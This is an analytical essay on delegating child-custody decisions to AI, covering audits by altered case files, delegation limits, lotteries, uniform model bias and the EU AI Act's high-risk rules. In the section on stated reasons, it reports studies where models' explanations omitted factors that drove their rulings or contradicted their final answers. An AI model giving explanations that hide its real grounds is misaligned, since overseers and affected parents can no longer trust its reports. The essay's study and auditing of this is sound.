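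How much a court should worry depends on why the better advocate wins. A lawyer may raise an important point that the other side missed, or may simply write better. Suttle and Lillis tried to separate these explanations by having each of two models argue against a copy of itself, where only one copy had a summary of the arguments from the real case. The copy with the summary won more often in all eight match-ups, but only one difference was statistically significant, so content seems to matter somewhat. Yet the models consistently ranked GPT-4o as the weakest advocate, and neither of two law graduates did. The graduates agreed on the better argument in only 100 of 180 pairs, so their judgments are not a very reliable standard either.

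In a custody case, an auditor could change only the writing style and keep the facts and arguments the same. If B won because of polished writing alone, the AI would have a clear defect. If B won because B's lawyer had noticed that A planned to move, the AI would be doing what a judge should do, and the unfairness would be that A had no lawyer to answer the point.

### Consistent and wrong

A program can pass many of these tests without considering the child. Suppose four programs rule on the original file, in which A is named first and has the earlier birthday. The last two programs use the earlier scores, which rate A's home higher for security and B's higher for achievement.

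| Test | Always picks the first-named parent | Always picks the parent with the earlier birthday | Gives security 50% of the weight | Gives security 70% of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Repeat the file** | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| **Exchange the sexes** | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| **Reverse the order** | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| **Change the birthdays** | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
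| **Make A violent** | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| **Polish B's argument** | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| **Ruling on the original file** | A | A | B | A |

The program that always picks the first-named parent gives the same answer whenever a file is repeated, but it would send the girl to a violent parent if that parent were named first. A court that tested programs only by repeating files would approve it. Reversing the order of the parents would expose this program but not one that relies on birthdays. The auditor would catch that one only by thinking to change the birthdays or by making a parent dangerous in the file.

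The last two programs pass every test but send the girl to different homes. They differ only in how much weight they give to security, and changing the file cannot show which weight is right. An audit can therefore prove that a ruling broke a definite rule, or that it depended on chance, a parent's sex or the order of the pages, but it cannot prove that the girl belongs with A.

Whether some behaviors count as defects depends on a prior choice of values. An AI that favors the parent with the higher income fails the irrelevant-fact test only if income is irrelevant to custody. Someone with authority over custody law has to decide whether it is before the audit begins, or the auditor will decide without saying so.

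Agreement between several models does not solve the problem, because models can share a prejudice, which peer prediction could also reward. In Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's experiment, the three models agreed with one another on 70% to 79% of answers but with the actual courts on only 46% to 54%. The courts may have been wrong on such hard questions, but the models' agreement is no evidence that the models were right.

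More detailed instructions can also produce agreement without accuracy. When Rhodes gave the four models a longer guide with worked examples, they agreed on 71 legal conditions that had previously divided them. They were right about 57.7% of these, whereas calling all 71 checkable would have been right 74.6% of the time. The answers used for scoring came mostly from another model, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, if a court writes longer instructions for its AI and the rulings become more uniform, it cannot assume that the rulings have improved.

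### Whether stated reasons explain a ruling

An AI's explanation of its ruling may not show how it decided, even if the explanation is clear. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme had a legal expert read pairs of answers in which the same model had reached opposite conclusions on the same question. The expert found no unsound analysis in any of them. The answers just weighed the arguments differently. Each explanation gave reasons for its own conclusion, but those reasons could not account for the model reaching the opposite conclusion on another run, since the input had not changed.

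Suttle and Lillis noticed the reverse problem in some of their trials, where a model's reasoning supported one party but its final line named the other. Comparing models with human judges is complicated. Posner and Saran observe that judges don't always give their real reasons in their opinions, and models learn partly from those opinions. In the car-accident case, the judges seldom mentioned the effect of the cap in their opinions, although it seems to have influenced many of them.

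An auditor can test a stated reason by changing the fact it relies on. Suppose an AI awards custody of a girl to parent A "because A provided most of her care". The auditor reduces A's share of the care from 70% to 30% and runs the case again several times. If the AI still chooses A, but now cites A's calm temperament, past care was not decisive. If swapping the parents' sexes changes the ruling but the explanation never mentions sex, the explanation omits a factor that affected the ruling.

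If a reason passes this test, that is good evidence that the fact it cites influenced the ruling, though other facts may have mattered too. The test doesn't show whether the fact deserved that much influence. For example, a program that awarded custody based on birthdays could pass if its stated reason was the birthday.

Stated reasons are useful even if they do not describe how the model reached its answer. B can show that A's share of the care was really 50%, or argue that the law does not allow the court to consider it. The court can also check whether the AI applies its stated reasons consistently. If the AI wrote in its ruling for A that past care outweighs a better school, an auditor can search the next hundred files for cases where it decided the other way.

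## Which parts of such a decision an AI could be given

An audit can give a court grounds to reject an AI, but it cannot show that the AI picks the better home, so the court would have to decide how much to delegate without knowing whether it does.

People usually have more safeguards when they delegate. An investor who lets a manager choose her shares relies on three things: the manager wants roughly what she wants, she can check the returns, and she can move her money elsewhere. A court that asked an AI where the daughter of Parents A and B should live could replace the AI overnight, which is easier than removing a judge. But it could not check the results, so it would seldom know when to do so. It also could not confirm that the AI shared its aims, because the best-interests standard does not settle how much security should count against achievement.

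Posner and Saran doubt that voters would accept a machine judge they could not influence through appointments. A legislature could choose the model instead, but its members would first have to agree on how a good model should weigh security and achievement.

### Services nobody can judge afterward

The economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni described a similar problem in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973) with credence goods, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using them. A person who buys a melon can judge it after one bite, but a patient who feels well after having his appendix removed still doesn't know whether he needed the operation.

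Buyers of credence goods can protect themselves by getting a second opinion, or by paying one expert for the diagnosis and another for the treatment. A second opinion works for car repairs because another mechanic can look inside the engine. In a custody case, a second AI could check whether the first had misread a hospital record, but not whether the girl would be happier with A.

Companies that sold custody rulings would therefore compete on things a court can see, such as price, speed and clear writing. Competition would probably improve these without improving the choice of home.

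### Limiting the permitted choices

The economist Bengt Holmström studied how to delegate decisions when the delegate cannot be rewarded for good results. In work that began with his 1977 doctoral thesis, he showed that it can help to limit the delegate's choices and let the delegate decide freely within those limits. The limits should be wider when the delegate's aims are closer to those of the person delegating.

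Suppose there is a best share of time for each child to spend with parent A, and it is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. An AI knows the best share in each case but always adds 20 percentage points for A, up to whatever maximum the law allows. A legislature that knows about this lean could do one of three things:

| What the law allows | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| **Always 50%** | 833 |
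| **Any share the AI chooses, with no maximum** | 400 |
| **Any share up to 80%** | 293 |

The second row lets the AI's answer exceed 100% on paper to keep the arithmetic simple. The 80% maximum helps because it stops the AI from adding the full 20 points when A should already have most of the time. The legislature can set this limit without ever learning whether a particular ruling was right.

Whoever sets the limits needs to know which way the AI leans. The AI also has to know something about the best share, because otherwise any freedom to depart from 50% would only add error. Nobody has shown that an AI knows the best share for two fit parents, so Holmström's argument supports narrow limits. A statute might fix parent A's share at 70% and let an AI propose which days of the week to use, since the parents can check a timetable against school hours and travel times.

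A court could consider an AI for four roles in the dispute between A and B:

| Role | What somebody could check | Who would still make a value choice |
|---|---|---|
| **Choosing the home** | Factual errors, breaches of definite rules, reliance on a parent's sex | Whoever sets the weights, perhaps a developer who does not realize it |
| **Finding the facts for a caretaking rule** | The account of past care, against records and witnesses | The legislature, which decides what care counts |
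| **Advising or mediating** | Whether the advice is accurate and the same for both parents | The parents, if they agree freely |
| **Running a lottery** | The odds and the draw | The legislature, which decides which cases qualify |

### A coin toss with reasons attached

One argument against letting an AI choose the home is that its choice may be no better than a coin flip but will look reasoned. Supporters of AI could answer that even a slight advantage over a coin flip would be worth having, because running a model is quick and cheap. If the homes differ by 20 points and the AI picks the better one 51% of the time, children gain an average of 0.2 points compared with a coin flip.

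But nobody can show that the figure is 51%. If the AI shares a common prejudice that tends to favor the worse home, the figure might be 45%, and the average child would lose a full point. A fair coin picks the better home half the time whatever anyone believes about families, so a court that prefers the AI is assuming, without being able to check, that the AI does better than that.

The AI has some advantages over a coin. It can respond to evidence that a parent is violent, and if it gives weight to past care, it will not encourage parents with weak claims as much as a free coin toss would. But a legislature could get both benefits by screening out unfit parents and then applying a caretaking rule.

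The appearance of reasoning is itself harmful if it persuades people that the evidence settled the matter. Posner and Saran showed how easily a model can supply new reasons for a fixed result. In their war-crimes appeal, GPT-4o always upheld a remorseful defendant's conviction when precedent supported it. They then told it to decide as a legal realist, a judge who also considers a ruling's moral and practical consequences. It still upheld the conviction every time, but now explained why doing so was good policy.

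In another version, Posner and Saran asked GPT-4o to assess the trial court's decision as a legal scholar. As with human judges, the defendant's personal story now affected its answers but never appeared in its explanations. Posner and Saran point out that an AI built to decide as judges really do would have to give reasons other than its real ones, and they find it hard to imagine a democracy accepting that.

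A court could avoid much of this by asking the AI for a threshold instead of a recommendation. In the earlier scoring example, A's home scored higher if security counted for more than about 56% of the total, and B's scored higher otherwise. An AI could report that threshold and how much it would change if the forecasts were wrong. The judge would then have to choose the weight for security openly. The scores might still be poor, but nobody would mistake the AI's arithmetic for a finding about where the girl should live.

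### One lean for every family

The other argument is that a single model used in every court would apply the same bias to every family. Suppose 100 judges each decide ten cases in which one parent lives in a small apartment, and each judge has a 60% chance of holding the right belief about how much this matters. If that belief decides the cases, an average of 400 of the 1,000 children will go to the wrong home, and the number will usually be between 300 and 500. If one model with the same 60% chance of being right decides all 1,000 cases, the average is still 400, but the actual number will be either zero or 1,000.

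Using one model does not increase the expected number of mistakes, but one possible basis for the objection is that errors do more harm when they all fall on the same group. If every court in a state underrated small apartments, poorer parents would have no chance of drawing a judge who thought differently. They might also give up their claims before reaching court, since their lawyers would know what to expect.

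Uniform decisions also make errors harder to discover. If one model decided every case the same way, researchers could no longer compare similar families who had come before different judges. A state could allow similar comparisons by using different rules in different courts for a few years, although some parents would resent being part of an experiment.

Giving these decisions to an AI may also stop customs from changing. Harašta and colleagues cite Czech justice ministry figures showing that mothers received sole custody in 86.6% of cases in 2012 and 64.5% in 2024, while awards to both parents rose from 5.2% to 27.4%. A model trained on 2012 rulings and then used everywhere would have favored the older pattern. Its developer could retrain it on newer rulings, but the model would already have influenced them.

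Buying models from several companies might not provide much variety. In the contracts experiment by Arbel and Hoffman, differently trained models kept giving the same answer. That answer was usually right, but models can also agree on a mistake. Asking one model to imitate several judges may not help either. GPT-4o predicted that, of five fictional judges with different philosophies, two would uphold the conviction in the war-crimes appeal, two would reverse it and one would abstain. But when Posner and Saran told it to decide the case by each philosophy in turn, it upheld the conviction every time.

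Supporters of a single model can reply that a statute also applies the same lean to every family. The primary-caretaker rule sends every child in B's position to the other parent, and few people object to it just because it is uniform. Once somebody finds a fault, a single model is also easier to correct than 100 judges. This reply is good if the legislature has openly adopted the lean and voters can have it changed, but poor if the lean came from a company's training data and no legislator ever discussed it.

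### Consistency, justice and responsibility

AI judges should interest people who value consistent rules. GPT-5 followed the law in every run of the car-accident case, while federal judges did so about half the time. Posner and Saran also discuss a study of bail in New York, where the law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to appear in court. A statistical model predicted this risk better than the judges did, and the study estimated that using it could cut jailing by 41.9% without increasing crime.

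Bail decisions in New York had an unusually clear test, because the law named one thing to predict and courts could see whether the defendants they released came back. Posner and Saran note that few important disputes depend on a single measure like this. A custody law based on the approximation rule would come close to using one, but the best-interests standard is very far from doing so. An AI could apply that standard consistently only by adopting weights that the law does not specify.

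Legal realists think that judges sometimes serve justice by departing from a rule, and the car-accident case gives them some support. The judges who tended to avoid Kansas's cap on damages took part in 2017 and 2018. A model that always applied the cap would have been following a law that the Kansas Supreme Court struck down as unconstitutional in 2019. The court's reason was that the cap interfered with the right to a jury trial, so the ruling does not prove that the judges were right to avoid it.

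Posner and Saran add that GPT-4o decided the war-crimes appeal much as law students had. They argue that the model must therefore be a worse judge than professionals, unless students are better judges than professionals. This assumes that experience improves judgment, which is plausible for appeals, where judges hear criticism from colleagues and higher courts. It is more doubtful for custody judges, who get little feedback.

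A realist could still say that judges notice when a rule produces an absurd result, such as when it counts against a father that he did little childcare during six months in the hospital. A court could preserve this ability by letting an AI apply the rule and a judge make exceptions. Posner and Saran imagine a similar arrangement for low-stakes disputes that mechanical rules can settle, with human judges reviewing the results. The stakes in custody cases are high, so the review would have to be easy to get.

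Other people hold that somebody must answer for the decision. If B loses custody, B can ask the judge to explain her decision, appeal it, or complain about her conduct. The judge can answer for whether she listened, followed the law and was honest about her reasons, though not for how the girl's life would have gone with B. No one can hold an AI responsible in this way, and its developer, the court and the legislature could each blame the others.

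This view allows some use of AI but requires that the person who signs the decision also makes it. A court could test this by giving many judges the same file, half with an AI's draft in favor of A and half with an equally good one in favor of B. If nearly all of them signed whichever draft they received, the AI would be choosing the home and the judges would only be taking responsibility for the choice. This is a real risk, because judges already tend to follow the recommendations of human evaluators.

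### Finding the facts

An AI could be more useful under a caretaking rule. It could go through school emails, medical records and the parents' calendars, list who did what, and point to the document behind each entry. A's lawyer could correct an entry by producing a better document. Most of these entries, unlike a prediction about the girl's security, concern facts that somebody once knew.

The main risk comes from gaps in the records. Arbel and Hoffman estimated that about two-thirds of the models' success at recovering missing contract terms came from general expectations about how such deals work, and a third from the wording of the particular contract. An AI that filled gaps in a family's history the same way would often assume that the mother had provided the care, because mothers usually do more. Although correct for most families, that assumption would be wrong for fathers like Timothy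 Lewis, whose case for custody of his daughter depended on recognition that his family was unusual.

An auditor could look for this by removing the records and asking the AI who had done most of the care. If it gave the same confident answer with and without the records, it might be relying on what families are usually like. The court could also require the AI to report any gaps in the records. Suppose the records cover 60% of the girl's care and show that A did 70% of that. A's share of all the care could be anywhere from 42%, if B did all of the rest, to 82%, if A did. Reporting only the 70% figure would hide that range.

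Somebody also has to decide whether laundry counts, how many years to look back, and how to treat a parent who changed jobs just before the separation. An AI could calculate A's share under several definitions, but the legislature should choose one in advance. Otherwise each parent will argue for the most favorable definition, and the AI's choice of definition will settle the case.

### Advising the parents

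Parents in family disputes already use AI. Harašta and colleagues describe people who cannot afford a lawyer turning to chatbots for legal help, and warn that a chatbot may be their first or only source of information. Posner and Saran report that judges, arbitrators and lawyers have also begun using language models for legal analysis, but they are describing legal work in general and do not say how common this is in family courts.

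Private advice can keep parents from settling. Suppose A's chatbot predicts that a court would give A 75% of the girl's time, while B uses a different one that predicts an equal split. If neither will accept less than the predicted share, they cannot agree. Going by the Czech study, a mother who asked Claude Haiku 4.5 and a father who asked Llama 3.3 could start about 15 percentage points apart, or 55 days a year, even if they described the family identically.

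The parents would probably describe their dispute differently, each leaving out things that helped the other, and some models change their answers easily after hearing one side. A shared adviser that saw both accounts would reduce this problem. If it told both parents to expect 65% for A, they might settle on that figure quickly, but any bias in the adviser would then carry over into the settlement.

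An AI mediator could help A and B find trades without predicting the court's decision. If A cares most about school nights and B about long holidays, both may prefer a schedule that neither would have proposed. Each parent can say whether an offer is acceptable, and the AI can learn from those answers. A court could check whether the AI relayed offers accurately and gave both parents the same legal information.

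A frightened parent may not consent freely, so a person trained to recognize coercion should speak to each parent alone before the AI begins. The AI's first proposal may also influence the result, so it would be safer to let the parents make the opening offers.

### Running the lottery

If a legislature chose to decide some cases by lot, it would have little use for an AI in the draw. A language model would be a poor substitute for a coin toss, because nobody knows in advance how likely it is to give each answer. Parents A and B could simply each write down a whole number in secret. The girl would live with A if the sum were even and with B if it were odd. Either parent can make the draw fair by choosing between odd and even at random, whatever the other does.

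The hard part is establishing, before the draw, that both parents are fit, that they shared the care about equally, and that they cannot divide the girl's week between them. An AI could help gather evidence on these points, but this fact-finding has the same problems as under a caretaking rule.

Courts already leave the choice of judge partly to chance when they assign cases by rotation. If an AI instead matched families with judges it predicted would suit them, it could influence many rulings even though judges would still write them.

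### What European law allows

The European Union's AI Act allows courts to use AI but places extra duties on systems that it classifies as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), these include AI intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret the facts and the law, or apply the law to a particular case. The guidelines are a draft for consultation, and the AI Act Service Desk's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* gives the same examples for courts. Applied to the case of A and B, they would probably lead to these results:

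| Use of AI | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| **Drafting the custody ruling** | High-risk |
| **Suggesting how precedents apply to A and B** | High-risk |
| **Helping a court-appointed psychologist analyze the family** | High-risk in some cases |
| **Checking whether a judge's finished draft overlooks a fact** | Exempt if it does no more than that |
| **Transcribing the hearing or listing documented events by date** | Not high-risk |
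| **Assigning the case to a judge by workload or specialty** | Not high-risk |
| **Helping B's lawyer write a submission** | Not high-risk under the rules for courts |

The high-risk rules would not cover an AI that listed every documented school pickup, but they probably would cover one that decided which parent's calendar to believe. A company cannot avoid the rules by splitting one system into several harmless-looking parts, or merely by having a person approve the result. But the treatment of case assignment seems too lenient for custody cases, where the choice of judge can matter so much.

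High-risk systems must have human oversight, and the Commission says the requirements ensure that these systems "perform accurately and as intended". A company could show that a tool for finding school records is accurate. For a tool that chooses between fit parents, it could show only that the tool follows some rule or agrees with past rulings.

Recital 61, part of the Act's introductory text, states that "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity", as reproduced by DATUREX, a German data-protection firm. A recital helps courts interpret a law but does not create a separate duty. This recital plainly counts against replacing the judge, but it does not specify how much of her reasoning she may take from a draft.

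These high-risk rules do not yet apply. They were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) announced a delay to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems such as those used by courts. The amending law came into force on July 27, 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). The rules were delayed partly because the technical standards were late. Only one standard, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's updated timeline, *AI Act* (2025).

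Even after 2027, much of the AI that affects families may fall outside these rules. Under the draft guidelines, the rules do not cover tools for parents and their lawyers, or mediation that ends in a voluntary agreement. Mediation might be covered if the result has legal effects, which the Commission leaves to national law and the facts of each case. Since most separating parents settle, a chatbot that tells parents like A what to expect from a court could influence more custody arrangements than any program a judge uses.
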